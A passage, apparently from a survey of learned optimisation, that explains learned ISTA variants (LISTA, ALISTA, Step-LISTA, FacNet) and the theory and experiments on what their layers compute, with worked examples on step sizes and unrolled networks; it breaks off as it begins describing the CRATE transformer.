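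Falling thresholds help because a fixed λ forces a trade-off between speed and accuracy. ISTA converges quickly to a vector far from x* when λ is large, and slowly to a vector close to x* when λ is small. Lowering λ along the way combines the speed of a large λ with the accuracy of a small one, and classical solvers already did this. Chen and colleagues tried a rule that starts λ at 0.2 and halves it whenever the iterates almost stop moving. The rule avoided the trade-off without any training, but a network with trained matrices was still much faster.

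The theorem also covers only very sparse signals. If A has 250 rows and 500 columns, WᵀA has rank at most 250 and its diagonal sums to 500, so the squares of its entries must sum to at least 500²/250 = 1,000. The diagonal contributes 500, which leaves at least 500 for the 249,500 off-diagonal entries, so at least one of them must be 0.0448 or larger in absolute value. This holds for every A of that size and every W, so the condition on s allows at most 11 non-zero entries in the signal. The experiments below used about 50.

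### What training found

Chen, Liu and Yin (2024) point out in *Learning to optimize* that theorems of this kind show that good parameters exist but don't show that training will find them. Evidence that training finds them has to come from trained networks.

Chen and colleagues trained 16-layer networks to recover x* from 250 measurements. The vectors x* had 500 entries, each non-zero with probability 0.1, and A was a fixed random matrix with unit-norm columns. They first trained ordinary LISTA without noise, leaving W₁ and W₂ free in every layer. The size of W₂ − (I − W₁A) and the threshold both fell towards zero in the later layers. The architecture did not force this, so on this problem training found the structure described by Theorem 1.

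They then built the coupling into the network, which removed two-thirds of its parameters. The coupled network matched ordinary LISTA's final accuracy, and its middle layers were more accurate. Ordinary LISTA can represent any coupled network, so training could have found those better middle layers but did not. Without noise, the coupled network's error fell roughly exponentially with depth, as in Theorem 2, although the signals had far too many non-zero entries for the theorem to apply. With noise, the error levelled off. Adding support selection clearly lowered the error from about the tenth layer on.

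The steady improvement from layer to layer is probably due in good part to the training schedule. Chen and colleagues added one layer at a time, so each layer was the last one for a while, with the loss applied directly to its output. Van Gorp and colleagues applied the loss only to the last layer and saw no such steady improvement. Gradual refinement across layers is therefore partly evidence of how the network was trained.

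The comparison with classical algorithms is also limited because ISTA and FISTA ran for only 16 iterations. This makes the comparison fair at equal depth, but it doesn't show how good their answers would be if they ran longer.

Chen and colleagues trained networks on noiseless data for matrices with condition numbers of 5, 30 and 50. Ordinary LISTA's accuracy stayed stable. A network unrolled from approximate message passing, another sparse recovery algorithm, got worse and fell behind LISTA at 50. The network with coupling and support selection remained the most accurate throughout, but it also lost accuracy as the condition number rose. Multiplying A and b by an invertible matrix changes the condition number, but without noise, W can undo the multiplication exactly. Suitable weights therefore exist for badly conditioned matrices too, so the loss of accuracy probably came from training.

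The extra structure helped only slightly on photographs. Image patches are only approximately sparse, so the theorems' assumptions fail, and there is no true code to train on. Together, coupling and support selection improved image quality over ordinary LISTA by 0.08 to 0.4 decibels, depending on the number of measurements.

### Correlated columns

Coherence arguments give only weak guarantees when the columns of A overlap strongly. Xin, Wang and colleagues (2016) had studied this case two years earlier in *Maximal Sparsity with Deep Networks?*, starting from iterative hard thresholding instead of ISTA. Iterative hard thresholding takes a gradient step, keeps the k largest entries unchanged and sets the rest to zero. Xin and colleagues required x* to be a fixed point of every layer, so that a layer given x* returns x*, and derived the same relation, W₂ = I − W₁A, for networks whose layers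 share weights.

The classical guarantee for this algorithm depends on the restricted isometry constant of A. This is the smallest δ for which

(1 − δ)‖x‖² ≤ ‖Ax‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖x‖²

holds for all vectors with a given number of non-zero entries. A small δ means that any few columns of A are close to perpendicular. If δ is below 1/√32, about 0.18, for vectors with 3k non-zero entries, then hard thresholding at least halves its error bound at every step.

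Suppose instead that every column of A is a small random vector plus a multiple of one common direction. The columns are then nearly parallel, and the guarantee fails. Multiplying both A and b by a matrix M that removes the common direction fixes this, with the loss of one measurement. The true vector still satisfies MAx* = Mb, and after rescaling the columns behave like random ones again. This is a form of preconditioning, which transforms a problem into an equivalent one that simple iterative methods solve faster. A network layer can absorb M into W₁ without extra computation. Xin and colleagues proved that suitable weights exist whenever the common part has low rank r, with the loss of about r measurements.

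No single M can help if the columns form many tight clusters, each with its own common direction. Xin and colleagues showed how to solve this case with weights that change from layer to layer. The early layers identify which clusters contain non-zero entries, and the later layers identify the entries within those clusters. Each layer also protects or excludes some entries based on the results of earlier layers. Every layer is a linear step followed by a threshold, but the network as a whole has two stages with different functions instead of one repeated update. Describing any single layer as "a thresholding step" would miss this difference.

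The network trained in the experiments kept much less of the source algorithm. It had 20 layers, used ReLU instead of hard thresholding, and predicted which entries of x* were non-zero instead of estimating their values. On a correlated 20 × 100 matrix, with 600,000 training examples, it identified these entries more accurately than ISTA, hard thresholding and the networks unrolled from each. Replacing ReLU with a function close to hard thresholding made it less accurate, as did training with a squared-error loss. The experiments measured only accuracy, not what individual layers computed, so they don't show whether training found the two-stage solution.

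### ALISTA: computing the matrix without data

If Theorem 2 describes a good W, there may be no need to train it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ALISTA*, proved that one matrix can serve every layer, multiplied by a different number γₖ each time:

xₖ₊₁ = S_θₖ(xₖ + γₖWᵀ(b − Axₖ))

Their network, analytic LISTA (ALISTA), uses a W computed from A before training. This W minimises the sum of squared entries of WᵀA while keeping ones on the diagonal, which is easier than minimising the largest off-diagonal entry. Training then sets only two numbers per layer, γₖ and θₖ.

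| Network | Matrices trained | Trained numbers (16 layers, 250 × 500) |
|---|---|---|
| LISTA with separate layers | W₁ and W₂ in each layer | 6,000,016 |
| Coupled LISTA | W in each layer | 2,000,016 |
| Tied LISTA | One W for all layers | 125,032 |
| ALISTA | None | 32 |

Liu and colleagues treat the search for W as an optimisation problem to solve numerically, while *Algorithm Unfolding for Block-sparse and MMV Problems with Reduced Training Overhead* (2022) gives a direct solution. When the rows of A are independent, a short calculation with Lagrange multipliers shows that each column is

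wᵢ = (AAᵀ)⁻¹aᵢ / (aᵢᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹aᵢ)

In the two-column example, this formula returns exactly (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25). In general, Wᵀ is Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹ with each row rescaled. The factor (AAᵀ)⁻¹ compensates for A stretching vectors by different amounts in different directions, much as M does in the construction of Xin and colleagues. An ALISTA layer therefore takes a gradient step on the squared error of preconditioned measurements, with a separate step size for each entry.

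On the 250 × 500 problem, ALISTA performed about as well as the coupled network with support selection, with and without noise. Without noise, it eventually reached the lowest error of all. It took six minutes to train, compared with about an hour and a half for the coupled network. Tied LISTA could have learned ALISTA's matrix, so training W on data brought no visible benefit.

The 32 trained numbers also followed the theory fairly closely. The proof sets θₖ/γₖ in proportion to the largest total error at layer k, and Liu and colleagues found this pattern in the trained network. The one departure they found was that the trained thresholds let through some small false positives (non-zero entries outside the true support), which the proof's thresholds are high enough to prevent. Lower thresholds gave more false positives but better final accuracy, so training settled on lower thresholds than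 the proof's. A second theorem states that with high probability the error can't fall faster than linearly. It assumes no false positives, so strictly it doesn't cover the trained network, but the measured error also fell no faster than linearly.

When trained to recover the true signal x*, each layer of the network still computes the residual, applies a matrix, adds the result to the estimate and soft-thresholds, as in ISTA. The matrix changes from a multiple of Aᵀ to one that reduces leakage, the thresholds fall with depth, and the layers approach x* instead of the Lasso solution. Transformers that recover sparse vectors from a prompt can use a version of the same update. The changes to the matrix and thresholds suit this target but are not general improvements to ISTA. Ablin and colleagues found that ALISTA fails when the goal is to minimise the Lasso cost.

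ALISTA also depends on having the right A. Liu and colleagues added small random errors to the matrix and included these perturbed matrices in the training data, but ALISTA and tied LISTA still did worse than FISTA. ALISTA beat FISTA again once a small additional network produced a new W for each perturbed matrix. So the trained step sizes and thresholds could carry over to a slightly different problem, as long as W changed with it.

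The 32 numbers are the same for every signal, but numbers trained to work well on average are often poor for an individual signal, as Behrens, Sauder and Jung (2020) note in *Neurally Augmented ALISTA*. They added a small recurrent network that chooses the step size and threshold for each signal as the layers run. This improved recovery, and the gain over existing methods grew as the number of measurements fell relative to the number of unknowns. *Hyperparameter Tuning is All You Need for LISTA* (2021) adapts to each signal with explicit formulas instead of a recurrent network. It also adds momentum, similar to FISTA's extrapolation. According to Chen, Liu and Yin, the whole network has only three numbers to tune.

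## Learned ISTA trained to minimise the Lasso cost

ALISTA's precomputed matrix works as well as a trained one for recovering x*, but it fails when the goal is to minimise the Lasso cost F. Ablin and colleagues explain this failure by proving that if training makes a deep network's outputs converge to Lasso solutions, its last layers must be steps of ISTA, the algorithm the network was unrolled from.

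Their training loss is F, evaluated at the network's output and averaged over inputs, so it requires neither true vectors nor precomputed solutions. They scale every input b so that its largest absolute inner product with a column of A is 1. The Lasso solution is then zero exactly when λ is at least 1, so a given λ has roughly the same effect for every input.

The network can copy ISTA, so at each depth the weights with the lowest possible loss do at least as well as ISTA on average, and their Lasso cost approaches the minimum as depth grows. Training may not find these weights, because the loss is not convex in them.

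### Why the last layers must be ISTA steps

Ablin and colleagues use the coupled layer from the previous section, with separate numbers α and β for the step and the threshold:

xₖ₊₁ = S_βλ(xₖ − αWᵀ(Axₖ − b))

Each layer has its own W, α and β. If αW = βA, the layer is an ISTA step of size β.

Their Theorem 4.4 concerns an infinite sequence of such layers. It assumes that the columns of A have unit length and that no two are equal or opposite. It also assumes that W, α and β converge as k grows, and that the outputs xₖ converge to Lasso solutions uniformly over all the scaled inputs b. Then the limits satisfy αW = βA, so the deep layers approach ISTA steps, with only the step size left to train.

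The proof first shows that a layer with the limiting parameters must leave a Lasso solution x̂ unchanged, for every b. This follows by continuity, because deep in the network a layer's input and output are both close to x̂ and its parameters are close to their limits.

Now take an entry j where x̂ is positive. The layer leaves this entry unchanged only if the correction cancels the threshold:

αwⱼᵀ(b − Ax̂) = βλ

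The test for a Lasso solution gives aⱼᵀ(b − Ax̂) = λ. Multiplying this by β and subtracting it from the line above leaves

(αwⱼ − βaⱼ)ᵀ(b − Ax̂) = 0

So αwⱼ − βaⱼ is perpendicular to the residual of every input whose solution has a positive entry j. To get enough residuals to prove that this vector is zero, Ablin and colleagues take b = aⱼ + ε, where ε is perpendicular to aⱼ. If ε is shorter than λ(1 − c), where c is the largest overlap between aⱼ and another column, the solution is 1 − λ at position j and zero elsewhere, so the residual is λaⱼ + ε. Setting ε to zero shows that αwⱼ − βaⱼ is perpendicular to aⱼ. Varying ε shows that it is also perpendicular to every direction perpendicular to aⱼ, so it must be zero.

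In the two-column example with λ = 0.1, the layer that applies the inverse of A and a threshold of 0.1 was exact for b = (1, 0), giving (0.9, 0). For b = (1, 0.02), the Lasso solution is still (0.9, 0), but the layer outputs (0.885, 0). An ISTA step leaves (0.9, 0) unchanged for both inputs. ALISTA would also use the inverse here, and no choice of α and β makes the layer exact for both inputs. ALISTA's matrix also fails in general because it is not a multiple of A, so Lasso solutions are not fixed points of its layers.

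### How much the assumptions matter

Uniform convergence is a strong requirement, because the proof relies on inputs in every direction around each column and real data may contain few of them. If the residuals in the data span only part of the measurement space, the proof constrains W only in that part. For example, a network trained only on multiples of the two columns could keep the inverse of A and still be exact on all its data.

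Training does not guarantee uniform convergence either. It lowers an average cost in a network of fixed depth, and two networks trained separately at depths 40 and 41 may have very different weights. The theorem applies to a single infinite sequence of layers.

The assumption that the parameters converge is easier to relax. If they only stay bounded, the same argument shows that αW − βA tends to zero, although the step size may keep changing. But α and β must not both shrink to zero. If they did, W could be anything, because the layers would hardly change their input.

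### Why longer steps are safe on sparse vectors

The fixed-point argument does not determine the step size, and Ablin and colleagues show that good step sizes can be much larger than ISTA's usual 1/L.

ISTA uses a step size of 1/L because L bounds the curvature of the squared error in every direction. If two successive iterates are non-zero only on a set of positions S, only the corresponding columns of A, denoted A_S, affect the step between them. Let L_S be the largest eigenvalue of A_SᵀA_S, which is never larger than L. For vectors that are zero outside S, the function that ISTA minimises at each step still lies on or above F when L_S replaces L. A step of size 1/L_S therefore cannot raise the cost if the new iterate is also zero outside S.

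Oracle-ISTA applies this rule. At each iteration it computes L_S for the current support S and tries a step of size 1/L_S. If a non-zero entry appears outside S, it discards the result and takes an ordinary ISTA step. When the Lasso solution is unique, the iterates reach the solution's support after finitely many steps. From then on, Oracle-ISTA keeps every step of size 1/L_S, and ISTA's standard convergence rates hold with L_S in place of L.

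In the two-column example, ISTA reaches (0.8874, 0) at step eight. Only the first column is active at that point, so L_S is 1 instead of 1.6. A step of size 1 gives the exact solution, (0.9, 0), while ISTA's ninth step gives (0.8953, 0).

For large random matrices, Ablin and colleagues give a formula for the ratio of L_S to L. By this formula, steps for a 64 × 256 matrix can be about 4.3 times as long as ISTA's when 13 entries are non-zero and 2.25 times as long when 64 are, so the gain is larger for sparser solutions. In tests on random 100 × 200 matrices, Oracle-ISTA always needed fewer iterations than ISTA, but it beat FISTA only when λ was large.

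Computing the eigenvalue L_S for each new support S takes a lot of computation in high dimensions, so Ablin and colleagues trained the step sizes instead. Their network, Step-LISTA, keeps Aᵀ fixed and learns only one step size per layer. They trained 20 layers on a 10 × 20 problem with λ = 0.2. The learned steps grew as the iterates became sparser, and most lay between 1/L_S and 2/L_S. Steps below 2/L_S still lower the Lasso cost while the support stays within S.

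Backtracking, a standard method, can also find longer steps without training. It tries several step sizes at each iteration and keeps one that lowers the cost enough. A conference reviewer asked Ablin and colleagues why anyone should train step sizes when backtracking exists. After they added a comparison, the reviewer judged backtracking to be on par with Oracle-ISTA, or perhaps better. Ablin and colleagues defend training by arguing that backtracking has to search again at every iteration and that its settings are hard to tune.

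*Learning Algorithm Hyperparameters for Fast Parametric Convex Optimization* (2024) trained ISTA step sizes on a family of Lasso problems. The learned schedule had several peaks far above the largest constant step that guarantees convergence, but the cost was within 10⁻⁹ of the minimum after 40 iterations. Such schedules can fail on unfamiliar problems. In *Learning Distributionally Robust First-Order Methods for Convex Optimization* (2026), one trained schedule solved many problems from outside its training distribution but diverged on a few. A more cautious training objective prevented the divergence.

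### Trained networks compared with the theorem

To test the theorem, Ablin and colleagues trained a 40-layer coupled LISTA on a random 10 × 20 problem with 1,000 training inputs. They gave λ as 0.1 in the main text and 0.05 in the appendix of an earlier version. In the deep layers, (α/β)W came close to A, as the theorem predicts, while in the early layers it stayed well away from A. But this is fairly weak evidence that training finds ISTA from other starting weights. If training starts from ISTA's weights, the deep layers may match ISTA simply because they have little left to improve and their weights barely change.

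A larger comparison used two 64 × 256 matrices, with 10,000 inputs for training and 10,000 for testing. One matrix was random, and the other had 8 × 8 images of handwritten digits as its columns, which overlap much more than random columns do.

| Network | Trained numbers per layer | Result at λ = 0.1 | Result at λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coupled LISTA | 16,386 | Lowest cost | Behind Step-LISTA |
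| Step-LISTA | 1 | Behind LISTA | Lowest cost |
| ALISTA | 2 | Did not converge | Did not converge |

At λ = 0.8 the solutions are very sparse, so Step-LISTA can take long steps, and learning one step size per layer is enough. At λ = 0.1 the solutions are less sparse and Step-LISTA cannot lengthen its steps much, so LISTA's advantage must come from changing the matrix.

Step-LISTA is the special case of LISTA with W set to A, so LISTA's worse result at λ = 0.8 is a failure of training. Ablin and colleagues found similar training and test losses, which suggests that the cause was difficulty with optimisation rather than overfitting. *Learning Acceleration Algorithms for Fast Parametric Convex Optimization with Certified Robustness* (2025) reports overfitting in a 30-layer LISTA with 7.5 million weights, which did clearly worse on test problems than on its 10,000 training problems. An algorithm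 with trained step sizes and momentum beat this network by orders of magnitude within 30 iterations.

### Where the early gain comes from

The theorem does not explain why early layers depart from ISTA. Moreau and Bruna (2016), in *Understanding Trainable Sparse Coding via matrix factorization*, proposed that these layers gain speed through a change of basis.

ISTA's bowl has the same curvature L in every direction, although the squared error is much flatter in some directions than in others. A bowl with the true curvature would allow longer moves along the flat directions. But AᵀA is usually not diagonal, so the entries would interact, and soft-thresholding could no longer minimise over each one separately.

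Moreau and Bruna therefore look for an orthogonal matrix Q, which rotates or reflects vectors, and a diagonal matrix D, such that QᵀDQ is close to AᵀA. In the rotated coordinates Qx, the curvature is nearly diagonal. The layer takes a step and soft-thresholds in these coordinates, with a different step size and threshold for each one, then rotates back. However, the layer then penalises ‖Qx‖₁ instead of ‖x‖₁.

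Their bound on the cost after one step contains both sources of error:

F(xₖ₊₁) − F(x̂) ≤ ½‖R‖‖xₖ − x̂‖² + δ(x̂) − δ(xₖ₊₁)

Here R = QᵀDQ − AᵀA measures the error in the curvature and must have no negative eigenvalues. The other error, δ(x) = λ(‖Qx‖₁ − ‖x‖₁), is the change in the penalty. ISTA leaves the coordinates unchanged, which makes δ zero but R large. Using the eigenvectors of AᵀA makes R zero but may change the penalty a lot.

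In the two-column example, the eigenvectors lie at 45 degrees to the axes. Starting from zero, one rotated step with R = 0 gives (0.779, 0.133), with a cost of 0.1068. ISTA's cost is 0.15 after one step and 0.1254 after two. Repeating the rotated step gives no further improvement, because (0.779, 0.133) already minimises the cost with the distorted penalty. Switching to ISTA after the first rotated step brings the second entry to zero at step five, compared with step eight for ISTA alone.

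The bound explains this pattern. The curvature error is multiplied by the squared distance to the solution, so it dominates far away and fades quickly nearby. The penalty error shrinks more slowly, and close to the solution the best Q approaches the identity, which gives back ISTA. Moreau and Bruna point out that improving an upper bound does not guarantee faster convergence. In a longer draft marked as unfinished, *Understanding the Learned Iterative Soft Thresholding Algorithm with matrix factorization* (2017), they derive a condition for random matrices with n columns and m rows. On average over such matrices, a small rotation improves the bound when

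λ(‖xₖ₊₁‖₁ + ‖x̂‖₁) ≤ √(n(n − 1)/m) ‖xₖ − x̂‖²

The right-hand side goes to zero as the iterates approach the solution, so the condition eventually fails.

To test whether LISTA gains speed in this way, Moreau and Bruna built FacNet, a network that trains only Q and D in each layer. On random 64 × 100 matrices, FacNet performed nearly as well as LISTA with about half as many free parameters. Both networks gained most in their first layers, and their last layers behaved like ISTA steps. A better starting point explained only part of the gain. When Moreau and Bruna trained a single linear map to choose the starting point and then ran ISTA, this method kept up with the networks for one iteration and then fell behind.

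Moreau and Bruna also designed a matrix to make the method fail, using randomly chosen rows of the discrete Fourier transform. The eigenvectors of AᵀA are spread over all the entries, so a rotation that diagonalises AᵀA turns sparse vectors into dense ones. The first layer still helped by choosing a better starting point, but after four layers LISTA, FacNet and ISTA had the same Lasso cost. Moreau and Bruna take this as evidence that LISTA needs a good change of basis to be faster than ISTA. Another possible explanation is that the rows of this matrix are perpendicular and equally long, so all its non-zero singular values are equal and preconditioning has nothing to correct.

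The gain was largest on images of handwritten digits, where 12 layers matched more than 1,000 iterations of ISTA. It was much smaller on patches of natural photographs, which vary more than digits do.

This account also affects how to read LISTA's intermediate vectors, because LISTA can reproduce FacNet's layers by passing on the rotated vector Qx and undoing the rotation with the next layer's matrix. That vector would be a poor estimate of x, even though a fixed rotation would recover a good one. The coupled layers that Ablin and colleagues studied cannot do this exactly, because they apply A directly to the vector they receive, but the early layers can still use an unusual W.

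### Why the two targets lead to different matrices

Chen and colleagues proved that a network converging to x* must have thresholds that go to zero, but their result leaves W largely unconstrained. Ablin and colleagues proved that W must be a multiple of A if the network converges to Lasso solutions. The results differ because the two networks converge to points with different residuals.

| | Converging to x* | Converging to Lasso solutions |
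|---|---|---|
| Residual at the fixed point, without noise | Zero | Not zero |
| Threshold in late layers | Goes to zero | Step size times λ |
| Matrix in late layers | Many choices of W | A multiple of A |

At a Lasso solution, the correction must cancel the threshold exactly for every input, which requires W to be a multiple of A. If the residual were zero, W would be unconstrained.

As λ falls, the Lasso solution approaches x*, so ISTA steps with a falling λ have the form that both theorems describe, with a weight matrix that is a multiple of A and thresholds that go to zero. ALISTA's matrix suits both targets when the rows of A are perpendicular and equally long and its columns have unit length, because ALISTA's formula then returns A itself.

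Neither theorem constrains the early layers. ISTA converges from any starting point, so almost anything could come before a long run of ISTA steps without changing the final answer. Finding ISTA in the last layers of a network is therefore poor evidence that the first layers run it too. But if a coupled network uses the same weights in every layer and converges to the Lasso solution for every b, then every layer is an ISTA step of the same size, and the network can improve on ISTA only by using a better step size.

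Later theorems cover far more general update rules, but we learn less from them about what a network computes. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Constituting Mathematical Structures for Learning to Optimize*, consider learned rules that converge to a minimiser and, in the limit, leave minimisers unchanged. For smooth convex functions, they prove that each update equals a matrix times the gradient, plus a bias that tends to zero. This form excludes very little, because the updates in any convergent sequence tend to zero, so the bias alone could be the whole update.

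The form is more useful as a design. The same researchers trained a recurrent network to set step sizes and momentum for random Lasso problems, each with a new A, and it performed better when they fixed the biases at zero. On problems made from natural images, the network converged to machine precision, while two learned optimisers with unrestricted updates had difficulty reaching a relative error of 10⁻².

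Martin and Furieri (2024), in *Learning to optimize with convergence guarantees using nonlinear system theory*, prove a similar result for smooth functions that need not be convex. Every algorithm that converges fast enough can be written as gradient descent with a small fixed step plus corrections whose squared sizes have a finite sum. Because this holds whatever the algorithm does along the way, being able to describe a network like this is no evidence that it runs gradient descent. The theorem for LISTA is more informative because a single matrix W has to work for every input.

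## Networks whose middle layers do not lower the objective

The theorems on learned ISTA constrain only the last layers, and the training loss often covers only the final output. A network can therefore solve its problem well while some of its layers raise the objective they were designed to lower. This happens even in plain gradient descent when training changes only the step sizes.

### Two gradient steps

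Suppose the objective is the squared error ½‖Ax − b‖² without a sparsity penalty, and A has at least as many rows as columns, with a single solution x̂. A gradient step of size γ multiplies the component of the error xₖ − x̂ along each eigenvector of AᵀA by 1 − γc, where c is the corresponding eigenvalue, called the curvature in that direction.

Suppose gradient descent runs on an objective whose curvatures lie between 1 and 9. The best constant step is 0.2, which multiplies the error by 0.8 along curvature 1 and by −0.8 along curvature 9. Two such steps leave at most 0.64 of the error in any direction. With a constant step longer than 2/9, or about 0.222, the error along curvature 9 grows at every step, so gradient descent diverges.

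Two unequal steps do better, even though one is more than twice that limit. The table gives the factor by which each step multiplies the error.

| Curvature | Step of 0.1277 | Step of 0.4605 | Both steps | Two steps of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.872 | 0.540 | 0.471 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.361 | −1.302 | −0.471 | 0 |
| 9 | −0.150 | −3.144 | 0.471 | 0.64 |

Together, the two steps reduce the error to at most 0.471 times its original size. The longer step alone makes the error in the direction with curvature 9 about 3.1 times as large, but the shorter step cuts that error to 15% of its size.

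Because the factors multiply, the order of the steps doesn't affect the final answer, but it has a large effect on the intermediate iterates. Suppose the starting error is 1 in each of two directions, with curvatures 1 and 9. The next table shows how far the objective is above its minimum and the distance to the solution.

| Steps | Cost at start, after one step, after two | Distance at start, after one step, after two |
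|---|---|---|
| 0.2, then 0.2 | 5, 3.2, 2.05 | 1.41, 1.13, 0.91 |
| 0.4605, then 0.1277 | 5, 44.6, 1.11 | 1.41, 3.19, 0.67 |
| 0.1277, then 0.4605 | 5, 0.48, 1.11 | 1.41, 0.89, 0.67 |

Every layer in the table is an exact gradient step on the same function. With the longer step first, the cost still rises almost ninefold before it falls. With the shorter step first, the cost falls and then more than doubles, while the distance to the solution shrinks at both steps. The second layer therefore looks harmful if one plots the cost and helpful if one plots the distance.

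### Why training chooses uneven steps

Training the step sizes of unrolled gradient descent often produces a zigzag of long and short steps. Takabe and Wadayama (2020) explained this pattern with Chebyshev polynomials in *Theoretical Interpretation of Learned Step Size in Deep-Unfolded Gradient Descent*.

After K steps, the error along curvature c has been multiplied by

p(c) = (1 − γ₁c)(1 − γ₂c)…(1 − γ_Kc)

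This is a polynomial of degree K that equals 1 at c = 0. Each step γₖ makes it zero at c = 1/γₖ, so choosing the steps means choosing the curvatures at which the error vanishes. A constant step puts all the zeros at the same curvature. Two steps of 0.2 remove the error along curvature 5 completely, which is more than necessary, but reduce it too little at both ends of the range. Spreading the zeros out works better. A rescaled Chebyshev polynomial has the smallest possible maximum absolute value over the whole range. It alternates between highs and lows of equal size, as in the values 0.471, −0.471 and 0.471 above.

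Let μ and L be the smallest and largest curvatures. The zeros of that polynomial give the steps

γₖ = 1 / ((L + μ)/2 + ((L − μ)/2) cos((2k − 1)π/(2K)))

For μ = 1, L = 9 and K = 2, the formula gives 0.1277 and 0.4605. The largest factor left after K steps is at most

2 / (rᴷ + r⁻ᴷ), with r = (κ + 1)/(κ − 1)

where κ is the condition number of A. In the example κ is 3, so r is 2, and the bound for two steps is 2/(4 + ¼), or 0.471. As K grows, the average factor per step approaches 0.5, compared with 0.8 for the constant step. That is the best rate any method using only gradients can guarantee on such problems. Momentum methods also reach it, but they have to remember the previous iterate.

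Longer schedules contain more extreme steps. With K = 6 and the same curvatures, three of the six steps exceed the limit of 0.222. The longest, 0.88, by itself makes the error along curvature 9 almost seven times as large.

Takabe and Wadayama compared this formula with trained steps. They used random matrices with 1,200 rows and 300 columns, whose curvatures lie roughly between 1 and 9. They trained the steps to minimise the average squared error of the final output from random starting points. The trained steps agreed closely across five trials, each with a new matrix. When sorted by size, they were also close to the Chebyshev steps, especially the shorter ones, and were closer with 15 steps than with six.

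The trained steps do not match the Chebyshev steps exactly, because the Chebyshev steps minimise the worst factor over the whole range of curvatures, while the training loss averages over the curvatures the matrix actually has. Training therefore produced a larger worst factor but smaller factors where the curvatures were most crowded. For six steps, the worst factor was 0.074 with trained steps, 0.029 with Chebyshev steps and 0.262 with the best constant step. In a run of 15 steps, the trained schedule had a slightly lower average error than the Chebyshev schedule, but the Chebyshev schedule did better when Takabe and Wadayama ran both repeatedly.

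The order of the steps seems to result from how the network was trained. Takabe and Wadayama added one step at a time, starting each from the same initial value, and a different initial value gave a different zigzag. By imitating this procedure, they arranged 11 Chebyshev steps in nearly the same order as the trained ones. Since the final loss is the same for every order, it can't determine which layers raise the cost and which lower it. The shape of the cost curve across these layers therefore reflects the training schedule more than the problem.

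This explanation is exact only for quadratic costs. In ISTA, soft-thresholding comes between the gradient steps, so their factors no longer simply multiply and their order matters. Trained ISTA schedules also contain very long steps, some of which are safe because the iterates are sparse.

The order of the steps matters for gradient descent too if something disturbs the network partway through. Suppose an error of 0.1 enters between the two steps of the example, along the direction with curvature 9. The error shrinks to 0.015 if the shorter step comes last, but grows to 0.31 if the longer step does.

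### Learned ISTA trained only on its final output

Training the whole update gives a network much more freedom than training only step sizes. In *Robust Stochastically-Descending Unrolled Networks*, Hadou, NaderiAlizadeh and Ribeiro (2023) first show the effect of this freedom on a small least-squares problem. They replaced the gradient in each layer with a small trained neural network and applied the loss only to the last output. On a test problem, the estimates moved in inconsistent directions, then jumped close to the solution in the last one or two layers. When they added noise at the third layer, the network finished further from the solution than it had started, while gradient descent recovered from similar noise.

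Their larger experiment used a ten-layer LISTA with separate weights in each layer. The inputs were small greyscale photographs with 1,024 pixels, A was a random matrix with 1,228 columns, and the targets were Lasso solutions computed with 10,000 iterations of ISTA. The trained network's final output was very close to the target. But after an initial drop, the distance to the solution hardly changed until the last layer, and the same was true of the Lasso objective. The size of the penalty stayed almost the same from the first layer to the ninth. Van Gorp and colleagues had also found high errors in the middle of a ten-layer LISTA.

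Hadou and colleagues got a similar flat curve when they trained the layers one at a time. This complicates the earlier explanation for the steady improvement in Chen and colleagues' networks. Applying the loss to each layer in turn may encourage gradual refinement, but it doesn't guarantee it. The two groups also used different targets, data and starting points, so it is hard to say which difference matters most.

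To obtain gradual improvement, Hadou and colleagues added a constraint for each layer:

average of ‖xₖ − x̂‖ ≤ (1 − ε) × average of ‖xₖ₋₁ − x̂‖

With ε set to 0.05, each layer must reduce the average distance to the solution by at least 5%. During training, each constraint has its own weight in the loss, which grows as long as the layer violates the constraint. Noise is also added between the layers, so that each layer has to make progress from points off the network's usual path. The constraints are mild. Ten layers that only just met them would still leave 60% of the starting distance, and the loss on the final output has to account for the rest of the reduction.

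The constrained network was as accurate at the last layer as the ordinary one, but both the distance and the Lasso cost now fell gradually across the layers. So an accurate final answer did not require the middle layers to be flat here. The usual loss does not distinguish between weights that produce a flat middle and weights that produce a gradual decrease.

In one variation, Hadou and colleagues removed the constraint from the first layer only, hoping that this layer would lower the objective a lot and the rest would continue the descent. Instead, the first layer moved away from the solution and raised the objective, and the constrained layers then reversed the increase. They take this to mean that the direction of an unconstrained layer is largely arbitrary.

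The constraints also made the network more robust to noisy images. Hadou and colleagues added noise to the test images and solved the Lasso again to get new targets. The ordinary LISTA was further from these targets than the constrained network at every noise level, and the gap widened as the noise grew. Training an ordinary LISTA with noise between its layers, but without constraints, made it more tolerant of noise there but hardly helped with noisy images. The descent constraints, rather than the training noise, therefore seem responsible for most of the gain on noisy images.

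They also prove a convergence result for a version of the constraint that uses the size of the gradient instead of the distance. If every layer in an infinite sequence meets the constraint with high probability, the smallest average gradient reached so far eventually falls below a bound. That bound is proportional to 1/ε, so with ε = 0.05 any gap between training and test averages is multiplied by 20. The theorem assumes that later layers keep meeting the constraint, but the trained network has only ten layers. For inputs from a different distribution, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the distance between the two distributions, and if that distance is large enough, it no longer rules out layers that raise the objective.

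A second experiment shows that whether the layers descend can depend on what is measured. The task was to fill in a 24 × 24 hole in the middle of a 64 × 64 photograph of a face, using five unrolled layers. Each layer takes a gradient step towards matching the visible pixels, then converts the image to a code with a trained invertible network, shrinks the code towards zero, and converts it back. Shorter codes correspond to images to which the model assigns higher probability. With or without constraints, the average distance to the true photograph fell steadily from layer to layer. Without them, however, the length of the code went up and down, even though every layer includes a step meant only to shorten it. The next layer uses its own trained weights to convert the image to a code, which could undo the shortening.

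Even the constrained networks need not follow their source algorithms closely. The constraint on LISTA requires progress on average but does not specify the direction. Hadou and colleagues regard this freedom as an advantage because a direction other than the gradient may be faster.

### CRATE, a transformer built by unrolling

Researchers have also derived a transformer from an objective. Yu, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction*, built an image classifier called CRATE, short for coding rate transformer. It splits an image into patches and keeps one vector, or token, for each patch. Let Z be the matrix with these tokens as its columns. The layers are meant to lower

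Rᶜ(Z) − R(Z) + λ‖Z‖₀

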